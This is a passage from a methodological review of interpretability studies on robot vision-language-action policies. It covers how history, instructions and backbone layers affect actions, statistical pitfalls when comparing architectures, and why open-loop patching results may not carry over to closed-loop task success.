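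Octo-Base, which has 93 million parameters to Octo-Small's 27 million, showed the same pattern. Only a fully black frame increased its reliance on history, and the increase was gone by layer 6. But the effects were much smaller. With the frame visible, patching at layer 0 changed the action by 0.029, compared with 0.339 in Octo-Small. The larger model's actions respond less to any such change, so Liao and Cao divided each effect by the effect of fully swapping the history in the same model. The result was 0.199 for Octo-Base, which is 31 percent of Octo-Small's 0.637. Dividing by the effect of fully swapping the current frame gave the same percentage.

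The 31 percent figure depends on the noise correction. If the noise floor is 0.16 in both models, and Liao and Cao subtracted it from the full swaps too, using squared distances would raise the ratio to about 55 percent. They call the drop "inverse scaling", but two model sizes with one training run each are weak evidence for a trend.

Octo-Base is more useful as a second training run of the Octo design. Its results suggest that the increased reliance on history is not specific to one set of weights and persists across a threefold change in size. CronusVLA's three runs all use the same weights, so they provide no such check, and the fall in its reliance on history may be an artefact of the noise correction.

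### Is one opposite pair enough?

Liao and Cao argue in their appendix that two architectures are enough to support their claim. They claim only that not all architectures use history in the same way, and one pair with opposite signs proves that.

They also explain that they tested no others because a suitable policy had to be public, take in several moments in time, and run on a consumer graphics card. OpenVLA-OFT receives several camera views, but all from the same moment. $\pi_0$, $\pi_{0.5}$ and the smaller policies X-VLA and ACT use a single frame by default. Another model, which they had already installed and loaded, also turned out to use only one frame when it runs. 3D-VLA and 4D-VLA policies need depth images, which the test set lacks.

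These reasons explain the small sample but do not make it more informative. The survey also leaves out MemoryVLA, MemER, TraceVLA and ContextVLA, which Liao and Cao group with CronusVLA as policies with added memory in their overview of related work. They do not explain this omission.

If the fall in CronusVLA is real, the existential argument holds for the narrow claim. But Liao and Cao also make the causal claim that the use of history depends on architecture, and their two policies differ in too many ways to support it.

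| | Octo-Small | CronusVLA |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 27 million | about 500 million |
| Pretrained vision-language backbone | no | yes |
| Robot data | recordings from many kinds of robot | final training on two datasets |
| Where history is stored | 256 tokens in every layer | one list of 896 numbers after the backbone |

Differences in size, pretraining or data could each explain why Octo and CronusVLA respond in opposite ways to patching. How a policy stores history is part of its architecture, but it also changes what patching measures. In Octo, later layers process the patched tokens, whereas CronusVLA's action head reads the patched summary directly. Octo's response also depends on the layer, with a clear increase at layer 0 and none at layer 6. Patching one location in each policy therefore can't separate the effect of the policy from the effect of the location.

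Liao and Cao's strongest claim is a "causal law", which states that injected history steers a policy only if the policy routinely uses history. In CronusVLA, injecting a donor's history moved the action 0.167 further towards the donor's action than a random injection did (interval 0.106 to 0.227). They describe Octo as inert, yet a similar test in Octo gave 0.069 (interval 0.043 to 0.094). The sample also contains only two policies, so any two properties that differ between them will correlate perfectly. Steerability therefore correlates with parameter count as well as it does with routine use of history.

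### Counting policies instead of frames

Architecture is a property of a policy, so a test for its effect has to treat each policy, not each frame pair, as one observation. Suppose three policies with one architecture all score higher than three with another. If architecture made no difference, any three of the six would be equally likely to have the highest scores. There are 20 ways to choose three from six, and only two of them separate the architectures completely, one in each direction. The smallest possible two-sided p-value in a permutation test is therefore 2/20, or 0.10, however large the difference is and however many frames the researcher tests.

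| Policies per type | Possible arrangements | Smallest two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 6 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 20 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 70 | 0.029 |
| 5 | 252 | 0.008 |

With two Octo models and one CronusVLA model, there are only three ways to assign the architecture labels, so a permutation test cannot give a p-value below 1/3. A t-test can give a smaller p-value on samples this small, but only by assuming a normal distribution, and a handful of policies is too few to confirm that assumption.

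The policies also have to be independent. $\pi_0$ and $\pi_{0.5}$ come from the same company and share much of their design, so counting them separately would be another case of pseudoreplication. And because nobody assigned architectures to published policies at random, even a p-value of 0.029 would establish only that architecture and the property are correlated.

### Changing one component at a time

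To show that architecture causes a difference between policies, researchers have to train the policies themselves. They could train two architectures of similar size on the same recordings, four times each with different random seeds. Four runs per architecture are just enough to reach a p-value of 0.029.

Swapping a single component would be a more specific test. A researcher could train two versions of Octo-Small, one with its normal head and one whose head, like CronusVLA's, can attend directly to a summary of the previous frame. If a black frame reduced reliance on history only in the version with the direct connection, that connection would be the likely cause. If it increased reliance on history in both, size, pretraining or data would be the more likely explanation.

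Wulff and Cangelosi draw a more cautious conclusion than Liao and Cao from a similar comparison. In GR00T N1.7, the effects of altered instructions rose and fell periodically across the layers of the action expert, in step with the layers that take in information from the backbone. The pattern was different in $\pi_{0.5}$, where their attribution patching was unreliable. Because the two models differ in more than how the backbone connects to the action expert, Wulff and Cangelosi call the link to architecture a hypothesis.

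The evidence from GR00T is still better than a difference between two policies alone, because the architecture predicts a specific pattern. By default, GR00T's expert can attend to the text only in every fourth layer. If researchers retrained it with access only in every eighth layer, the peaks should move further apart.

*How VLAs Fail Differently* (Gupta, 2026) compares two public policies trained on the same dataset, without retraining either. The task is PushT, a simulation in which a robot pushes a T-shaped block onto a target. Diffusion Policy refines random noise into a movement, while VQ-BeT chooses from a learned list of movement codes. On the same 200 starting situations, with the same criterion for success, they succeeded about equally often (58 and 56.5 percent), so general competence cannot explain their other differences. VQ-BeT broke a speed limit 1,847 times and Diffusion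 Policy 772 times, and VQ-BeT's movements were 2.7 times as jerky. Jerkiness predicted VQ-BeT's failures with a score of 0.88, where 0.5 is chance, but did not help predict Diffusion Policy's (0.41).

The shared dataset rules out the task and the data as explanations, but Diffusion Policy has 262 million parameters and VQ-BeT has 37.5 million, so size could explain the difference. Each policy also has only one checkpoint, and the 200 seeds vary the starting situation, not the training. Gupta nevertheless describes two families, discrete and continuous, and places a third policy, ACT, between Diffusion Policy and VQ-BeT with a jerkiness score of 0.69. ACT performed a different task with two arms and 14 joints, which Gupta acknowledges as a partial confound. The proposed mechanism, sudden jumps between codes, is plausible. Retraining VQ-BeT with longer and shorter lists of codes would test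 it directly.

### What held across six policies

*Not All Features Are Created Equal*, which first appeared in March 2026 and has since changed considerably, is a much broader study. Grant, Zhao and Wang studied six policies in more than 420,000 episodes, almost all simulated. In their main experiment, they recorded a policy's activations during task A and inserted them into a run that used task B's scene and instruction. The override rate is the share of cases in which the resulting movement resembled task A more than task B. They normally exclude ties, which are cases where the two resemblances differ by 0.05 or less.

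| Policy | Parameters | Override rate | With ties counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | 3 billion | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 7 billion | 96.4% | 77.9% |
| X-VLA | 1 billion | 99.8% | 39.5% |
| SmolVLA | 450 million | 52.1% | 52.1% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 3 billion | 57.0% | 6.7% (by gripper velocity) |

The sixth policy, ACT, has 80 million parameters and takes no instruction. The injection had no effect on its output, so ACT provides no evidence about transfer between tasks.

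The ranking depends on the metric. X-VLA has the highest rate when ties are excluded but a low rate when they are included, because 60 percent of its steps were ties, compared with 0.3 percent for $\pi_{0.5}$. Grant, Zhao and Wang warn against comparing architectures across metrics.

The lower rates are also hard to interpret. Injecting random activations of the same size into $\pi_{0.5}$ gave an override rate of 45.5 percent, because a disrupted movement resembles either task about equally often. SmolVLA's rate of 52.1 percent, with an interval from 48.4 to 55.7, is not clearly above chance. But that rate is the average of 78.6 percent for injections into the action expert and 25.6 percent for injections into the backbone, so the expert's activations do seem to carry some information about task A.

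Some findings held more widely. In all five policies that take instructions, a probe identified the type of instruction with over 99 percent accuracy. In four of the five, editing the backbone was enough to make the policy carry out a chosen task when the instruction was meaningless filler. $\pi_{0.5}$ succeeded in 137 of 150 episodes with such an edit and 12 of 150 without it. In the fifth policy, OpenVLA-OFT, the edit made little difference (8 of 30 episodes with it, 6 of 30 without). The kind of edit that worked also varied. Adding a single direction to all the instruction tokens worked in 113 of 150 episodes for $\pi_{0.5}$ but in none of 150 for SmolVLA, which needed a different change for each token.

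Policies differed in how much they needed an instruction. On one set of LIBERO tasks, success without an instruction was 96 percent for OpenVLA-OFT, 70 percent for GR00T, 60 percent for X-VLA, 32 percent for $\pi_{0.5}$ and zero for SmolVLA. An earlier version of *Not All Features Are Created Equal* attributed sensitivity to language to task structure and "not architecture", but the current version attributes it to both.

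Even this revision may overstate the effect of architecture, because two SmolVLA checkpoints differ almost as much as the five architectures do. Without an instruction, the checkpoint for LIBERO failed in all 500 episodes. The checkpoint for MetaWorld, another set of simulated tasks, succeeded in 82 percent of episodes on easy tasks without an instruction and in 85 percent with one. Both checkpoints have the same architecture, so the gap must come from the tasks, the training data or details of the configuration.

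Grant, Zhao and Wang varied only the amount of fine-tuning data. They fine-tuned $\pi_{0.5}$ on 168, 512 and 1,693 episodes with the same procedure and seed, and the injected task prevailed in all 54 runs at each size. A shortage of fine-tuning data therefore does not explain the high override rate, at least within this range.

### Whether a tool measures the same thing in each policy

Researchers developed most interpretability tools for language models. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Mechanistic Interpretability of Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) argues that these tools depend on convenient features of a language model's design, including a single stream of activations, one matrix that turns the final activations into word scores, layers that are all alike, one pass per output, and a correct next word to check against. The guide gives a caution for each of seven such features and sorts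 VLAs into seven types, each of which lacks between two and six of them. The tools still return plausible numbers for these policies, but they no longer mean the same thing.

In their injection experiments on $\pi_{0.5}$, Grant, Zhao and Wang overwrote the last two of the expert's 18 layers with activations from a recorded run, leaving almost no later computation that could change the movement. When they also reused the recorded run's noise, the output matched the recorded action exactly. An override rate near 100 percent is therefore almost guaranteed, whatever the activations represent. In 50 trials on a real robot arm, they moved the object 10 to 15 cm, and the injected policy always reached for the old position, as a plain replay of the recorded actions would.

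SmolVLA's code bypasses the usual point of access, so the researchers could not replace a layer's whole output. They replaced only what the token-by-token processing step adds to the stream and left the rest intact. They attribute SmolVLA's lower override rate to the way its backbone and expert are interleaved, but the weaker intervention could also explain it.

Noise adds another difference. Overwriting the late layers fixes the direction of every refinement step in a flow-matching head, so the head can no longer correct for its own random start. The action becomes

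$$x = a_{\text{source}} + (\epsilon_{\text{new}} - \epsilon_{\text{source}}),$$

where $a_{\text{source}}$ is the recorded action and the two $\epsilon$ are the random starts of the new and the recorded run. If the recorded run started at −0.3 and the new one starts at 1.2, the output is off by 1.5. In two trials with fresh noise, Grant, Zhao and Wang measured errors of 2.18 and 3.73 for an action of size 1.03. They matched the noise on the real arm but not in their main simulations. OpenVLA-OFT's regression head is free of this error.

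Token pooling can also make architectures appear to differ. Grant, Zhao and Wang trained sparse autoencoders, networks that rebuild activations from a small number of active features. They replaced a policy's activations with the rebuilt ones while it ran, either token by token or with one average for all tokens.

| Policy | Success, unmodified | Token by token | Averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | 89.9% | 81.3% | 3.3% |
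| OpenVLA-OFT | 95.4% | 80.1% | 7.3% |
| X-VLA | 95.2% | 50.6% | 80.4% |
| SmolVLA | 67.3% | 67.2% | 66.4% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 83.9% | 80.0% | 82.6% |

They conclude that the right kind of pooling depends on the architecture, but it also depends on how they write the result back. When they added the autoencoder's edit to the original activations instead of replacing them, success with averaging rose from 0 to 73 percent in OpenVLA-OFT and from 2 to 82 percent in GR00T, each in a single test setting. They report no such test for $\pi_{0.5}$. Replacing only part of SmolVLA's activations may again explain why the kind of pooling made no difference in that model.

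Pooling also complicates Liao and Cao's comparison of Octo and CronusVLA. They say the two policies encode history identically because $A_4$, the score for information unique to the previous frame, is near zero in both. But they pooled 256 tokens for Octo, while CronusVLA has a single vector, which needed a repaired probe. Near-zero scores from two different probes do not show that the policies encode the same thing.

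Differences between policies can also come from how they output actions. In the original OpenVLA, inserting reconstructed activations at any layer but the last reduced success to zero, although the reconstructions captured 87 to 96 percent of the variance. OpenVLA outputs action values as discrete bins, so a small error can push a value into a neighbouring bin, and each predicted bin influences the next. OpenVLA-OFT, which has the same backbone but outputs continuous values, kept a success rate of 99.2 percent in the corresponding test. The drop to zero therefore reflects OpenVLA's output format and does not show that every layer of its backbone is indispensable.

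### A missing mask that looked like a weak policy

Software can create a false architectural difference even when no interpretability tool is used. OpenVLA uses causal masking, which lets each token attend only to earlier ones. OpenVLA-OFT predicts all its action values in one pass and needs attention in both directions, so it uses a modified copy of a standard library. The copy removes the mask but has the same version number as the original, 4.40.1.

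Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency*, ran OpenVLA with the modified copy of the library and got a success rate of 30.0 percent on LIBERO's spatial tasks, against a published 84.7 percent. With the original library, OpenVLA succeeded in 85.6 percent of 250 episodes. The modified copy produced no error message, and the actions looked plausible. On identical images and instructions, the two versions led to different bins in three of the seven action dimensions.

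OpenVLA-OFT reached 97.8 percent with the modified copy. Anyone who ran both policies in that environment would have measured a gap of 68 percentage points and might have attributed it to the regression head. The real gap is about 12 points, and some of it may be due to OpenVLA-OFT's additional inputs from a wrist camera and the robot's joint state.

A missing causal mask would also distort localisation claims. In OpenVLA, the image tokens come before the instruction, so the mask normally keeps information about the instruction out of them. Without the mask, a probe might find the instruction in image tokens that never hold it in normal use.

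Li and colleagues ruled out three other explanations before they compared the installed libraries line by line. Because the version number does not reliably indicate how a library behaves, their program now tests the behaviour at start-up. It builds a two-layer model, changes only the later tokens, and exits if the activations at the first position change.

A simpler check, which works for any architecture, is to reproduce each policy's published success rate before examining its internals. Li and colleagues needed only 20 episodes to notice the missing mask because the success rate dropped so much. A researcher would need about 115 episodes to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a drop from 84.7 to 74.7 percent.

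## From single predicted actions to completed tasks

A policy can be set up correctly and still behave differently on recordings than on a robot. All of Liao and Cao's measurements are open-loop, so no robot carried out the actions that Octo predicted. A layer that hardly affects one prediction could still affect the whole task, because the robot may reach situations that no recording contains, or because small shifts in its actions may add up over many steps.

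Liao and Cao reply that open-loop testing "bounds scope, not the localization". Their claim is about where history enters the predicted action, and they argue that closed-loop behaviour follows from those predictions. They are right about single predictions on their 250 frame pairs, because nothing a robot would have done afterwards can change those results.

Some of their conclusions go further, however. They write that such policies fail at tasks requiring memory because the stored history duplicates the current frame, but Octo attempted no tasks in their experiments. They also conclude that Octo rarely needs its fallback, since only three of the 250 pairs showed a naturally hidden or darkened object. But those pairs come from demonstrations, and a policy that misses a grasp and leaves its arm in front of the camera may lose sight of the object far more often.

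Shi and colleagues blocked attention in a few layers at a time while a simulated robot worked through whole tasks, so researchers can test task success layer by layer. Liao and Cao also claim that closed-loop runs cannot localise anything layer by layer, because patching needs an input that stays the same. Two runs do receive different images once their actions differ, but a simulator can save the exact state at any moment of a robot's own run, and a researcher can then patch every layer on that input.

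### Situations that only the robot's own errors produce

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Let It Be Simple*, compared a small VLA with a version that does not receive the robot arm's state. The two were about equally accurate on recorded demonstrations, with an error ratio between 0.93 and 1.03. In closed loop, removing the arm state cut success from 99.6 to 18.2 percent on LIBERO's object tasks and from 85.2 to 2.0 percent on its long tasks.

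They then saved simulator states from just before the grasp and let both policies continue from those states. Each figure is the success rate over 36 continuations.

| Policy that continues | From the full policy's successful runs | From the reduced version's failed runs |
|---|---|---|
| Full policy | 100% | 94.4% |
| Version without arm state | 38.9% | 5.6% |

The full policy completed nearly all of the failed runs from that point, so they were still recoverable. The reduced version did much worse when continuing its own failed runs than when continuing the full policy's successful ones, so part of its problem was the situations it had created. But it also failed in 61 percent of continuations from the successful runs. This experiment compares accuracy, and patching might well have shown that the full policy uses the arm state. Still, two policies that match closely on recordings can differ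 greatly on whole tasks.

In *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) found, as Grant, Zhao and Wang did, that OpenVLA fails when a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions replace its activations. Success fell to zero even at layer 16, where the reconstructions captured 99.9 percent of the variance. In most failed runs, the arm almost stopped moving and stayed that way. Tests on recorded inputs are unlikely to reveal this failure, because it depends on feedback: a motionless arm gives the policy the same image again, which leads to the same near-zero action.

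Open-loop tests can also understate how much a policy relies on an input. Malili (2026), in *Imitation Policies Learn a Proprioceptive Anchor*, trained policies in simulation on object positions with random errors added. Such a policy can partly ignore the unreliable reading, because the arm's own position also indicates where the object is: in demonstrations, the arm is usually heading there. The share of a change in the reading that reaches the action is

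$$\alpha = \frac{V}{V+s^2},$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of the reading errors and $\sqrt{V}$ is the typical error of the position inferred from the arm. For diffusion policies on one task, $\sqrt{V}$ was about 6.5 mm, estimated from policies trained with errors of 12 mm. With errors of 24 mm, the formula gives 42/(42 + 576), or 7 percent, and the measured share was 9 percent.

In closed-loop tests, Malili shifted every reading by 10 mm for the whole episode. The point where the gripper closed moved by more than the open-loop share of that shift in all 15 policies that met criteria fixed in advance, and by at least 80 percent of it in eight of them. The arm's position no longer provides independent evidence, because the policy put the arm there. As a simplified example, suppose $\alpha$ is 0.25, so each prediction moves the aim a quarter of the remaining distance to the false position,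 and the arm follows. The first prediction moves the aim 2.5 mm, and after five the aim is off by 7.6 mm.

This can reverse a ranking of layers. Suppose the reading affects the action through one layer and the arm's position affects it through another. Patching on recorded inputs would rank the second layer far above the first, even though the reading would still largely determine where the gripper closes over a whole episode. Malili's policies receive coordinates instead of images, so the size of the effect in VLAs is unknown.

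### Small shifts that build up

Suppose an intervention shifts every action by $\delta$, and the robot carries over a fraction $\lambda$ of its existing deviation from one step to the next:

$$e_{t+1} = \lambda e_t + \delta.$$

With $\delta$ = 1 mm and $\lambda$ = 0.5, the policy corrects half its deviation at each step, and the deviation levels off at 2 mm. After 50 steps, the deviation reaches 50 mm with $\lambda$ = 1 and exceeds 200 mm with $\lambda$ = 1.05. The open-loop measurement is 1 mm in all three cases.

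*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) defines exponential compounding as closed-loop error that is exponentially larger than the error on the demonstrator's own data. The proof in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) constructs a system in which a factor corresponding to $\lambda$ exceeds one. In real tasks, this factor varies from moment to moment. *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking* (2026) reports that a model could partly predict from observations whether a small action error would grow or shrink, but was worse at predicting how fast. An open-loop average over many frames weights moments when errors shrink and moments when they grow equally.

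*When to Ask for Help* (2026) describes an extreme case in which a fine-tuned policy was only centimetres off on held-out recordings but completed none of its simulated episodes. Its errors fed back through the robot's state until the policy commanded a position out of reach, which ended each episode within 23 steps. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) likewise found that coherent single predictions from OpenVLA and OpenVLA-OFT did not produce stable movements on a real robot arm.

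For Octo, this matters above layer 6, where replacing the history tokens still shifts the action slightly. The policy can probably see and correct most of the resulting deviation when its view is clear. Small shifts are more likely to accumulate when the frame is black, because the policy cannot see where the arm has gone. Liao and Cao found that Octo relies most on history in this condition.

### A narrow band of layers in three policies

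*Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* (October 2026) starts with open-loop patching and then tests the result on whole tasks. It covers $\pi_{0.5}$, MolmoBot and MolmoAct2, whose action experts receive information from every backbone layer. The researchers replaced the information passed through one of these connections with the donor's version, leaving the backbone's computation unchanged. They used 13 pairs of household objects, each in two left–right arrangements, and the same noise across runs.

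They measured how far the patch moved the gripper's predicted path towards the other object:

$$E = \frac{\mathbf{p}^\top \mathbf{r}}{\|\mathbf{r}\|^2}.$$

Here $\mathbf{p}$ is the shift from the unpatched path to the patched one, and $\mathbf{r}$ is the shift from the unpatched path to the one the policy predicts when the instruction names the other object in the same scene. An $E$ of 1 means the patch moved the path the whole way toward the other object's path. Like the directional measure for single actions, $E$ ignores movement in other directions, so the researchers also computed total displacement and found the same peaks.

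| Policy | Highest $E$, one connection | Highest $E$, three neighbouring connections |
|---|---|---|
| MolmoBot | over 0.50 | almost 0.70 |
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | over 0.35 | over 0.70 |
| MolmoAct2 | almost 0.30 | over 0.40 |

MolmoBot's peak was at layer 24 of 36, and most other layers had little effect. To find out what the connections carry, the researchers also used donor runs with a different requested object and a different arrangement. Suppose the target is an apple on the left in the original run and a banana on the left in the donor run. If a connection carried the object's identity, the patched robot would go right, where the banana is in the original scene. If it carried the target's location, the robot would still go left. The magnitude of $E$ was at most 0.022 at every connection, which points to location. Patching selected tokens inside the backbone supported this reading.

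But the band is not the only route. When the researchers patched every connection except the strongest one or the strongest three, the path still moved noticeably towards the other object.

All these patches apply to the first time step, when both objects are visible and the arm has not moved. Later steps may depend on other parts of the network. Jin and colleagues suppressed single features in $\pi_{0.5}$'s action expert on 12 tasks and found that the effect depended on timing. The success rate was 71.1 percent with suppression in the last 30 steps before completion, 58.3 percent in an earlier 30-step window, and 16.7 percent throughout the run. On one task, 33 percent of runs succeeded with late suppression and 80 percent with early suppression, but on another, 47 percent succeeded with late suppression and none with early suppression.

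### Whole tasks with one or three connections

*Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* also builds versions of MolmoBot whose action expert reads only a few layers, and tests each version on the same 3,000 simulated episodes, 1,000 for each of three kinds of task. In the two placing tasks, an episode counts as a success if the robot reaches the goal at any point during it.

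| Layers read | Training | Pick up | Pick and place | Place next to | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 36 | released policy | 62.0% | 57.4% | 21.2% | 46.9% |
| 23–25 | from scratch | 57.7% | 59.2% | 23.3% | 46.7% |
| 24 | from scratch | 63.0% | 53.0% | 20.8% | 45.6% |
| 23–25 | fine-tuned | 56.8% | 55.4% | 23.1% | 45.1% |
| 24 | fine-tuned | 54.7% | 54.0% | 24.9% | 44.5% |
| 12 | fine-tuned | 25.7% | 20.9% | 6.9% | 17.8% |

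"From scratch" means that robot training restarted from the vision-language model. Reading only layers 23 to 25 cut computation by a third and lowered the average by 0.2 points. If the episodes were independent, the 95 percent interval for this difference would run from a loss of about 2.7 points to a gain of about 2.3. Performance in picking up objects, however, fell by 4.3 points, which is right at the usual threshold for significance.

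The comparison between layers 24 and 12 is the best evidence for the location. Both versions started from the released policy, were fine-tuned for 50,000 steps and kept a single connection, but their averages differ by 26.7 points. Patching at the first time step therefore identified a connection that could support whole tasks, including grasping and placing.

But layer 12 is the only control outside the band, and it comes so early that the backbone may not yet have computed the target's location. A version that reads only layer 30 would be a harder test, because the location may still be present there even though the original action expert makes little use of that layer. If it did as well as the version reading layer 24, success would depend on where the information is available, and the test would not confirm where the original policy reads it.

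For the same reason, a retrained policy that works with layer 24 alone does not prove that the original relied only on that layer. Each backbone layer adds to the activations it receives, so layer 24 may contain information that the original expert took from earlier connections. Retraining can teach the expert to take that information from layer 24 instead, or teach the backbone to put it there. The appreciable effects outside the band are direct evidence that the original used other connections too. A closer test would keep the released policy's weights fixed, replace the activations from the other 33 connections with averages over many scenes, and let the robot attempt whole tasks. A drop in success would still be ambiguous, because the expert has never received such averages, but unchanged success would be strong evidence that the band is enough.

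The researchers also tested $\pi_{0.5}$ on a real robot, with one version reading all 18 layers and the other only layers 14 to 16. After the same kind of fine-tuning, the full version succeeded in 64 of 100 trials and the restricted one in 67 (p = 0.77). With so few trials, the 95 percent interval for the effect of the restriction runs from a loss of about 10 points to a gain of about 16. The researchers did not test a version restricted to other layers, so these trials show that the restricted design is workable but provide little evidence about where the policy processes information.

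The two versions did differ in speed. The median duration of successful trials, averaged over seven tasks, was 34.9 seconds for the full version and 26.5 seconds for the restricted one (p = 0.01). The restriction reduced computation by only about 5 percent, so faster processing does not explain the difference. The restricted policy must have moved differently, which the success rate did not show.

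### When the motion changes but the success rate does not

Jin and colleagues found the same kind of discrepancy when they changed features directly. They multiplied the activation of single features in $\pi_{0.5}$'s action expert by 1.5 while the robot placed a bowl. Amplifying one feature raised the bowl's maximum height by 6.1 cm on average, and amplifying another on a different task raised it by 7.2 cm. The robot still succeeded in all 30 trials of the first task and all 20 of the second, so the success rate did not reflect either effect.

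These were the most striking of several features screened, so the effect sizes are probably too high. In a later experiment with a different feature and 30 new starting states, the increase was 0.95 cm, with an interval from 0.43 to 1.46 cm. Setting that feature to zero made all 30 trials fail, but halving it left 29 successes. The success rate hardly changes under smaller disturbances, then drops sharply when the disturbance is large enough to ruin the task.

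Changes in success rate also take many more episodes to detect. An 80 percent chance of detecting a fall from 95 to 90 percent requires about 430 episodes per condition, whereas 30 pairs of runs were enough to detect a change of about a centimetre in height. A policy may therefore use a component even if a researcher removes it and finds the success rate unchanged.

Measures of motion need their own baseline. Yao and colleagues point out that slight differences caused by the action noise can accumulate through feedback into different paths. The distance between two unmodified runs is therefore the noise floor for a whole episode, and it may grow with time. Jin and colleagues used randomly chosen features as a baseline in OpenVLA. Where both the original and the modified run succeeded, the gripper's path shifted by an average of 4.47 cm when they switched off features linked to events such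 as a grasp, and by 1.84 cm when they switched off random features.

The outcome to measure depends on the claim. A researcher who wants to justify removing a connection needs the success rate, with the largest acceptable drop set in advance. A researcher who claims that a layer affects the movement also needs the path, the grasp point or the duration. For Octo, a suitable closed-loop test would replace the history tokens with averages over many scenes, from layer 6 onward in one set of simulated episodes and from layer 0 onward in another. If the success rate and the path stayed within preset limits in the first set but not in the second, the layer 6 cutoff would hold for completed tasks as well as for single predictions. Some episodes should include moments when the camera's view is blocked, because Octo relies on history most at those moments.
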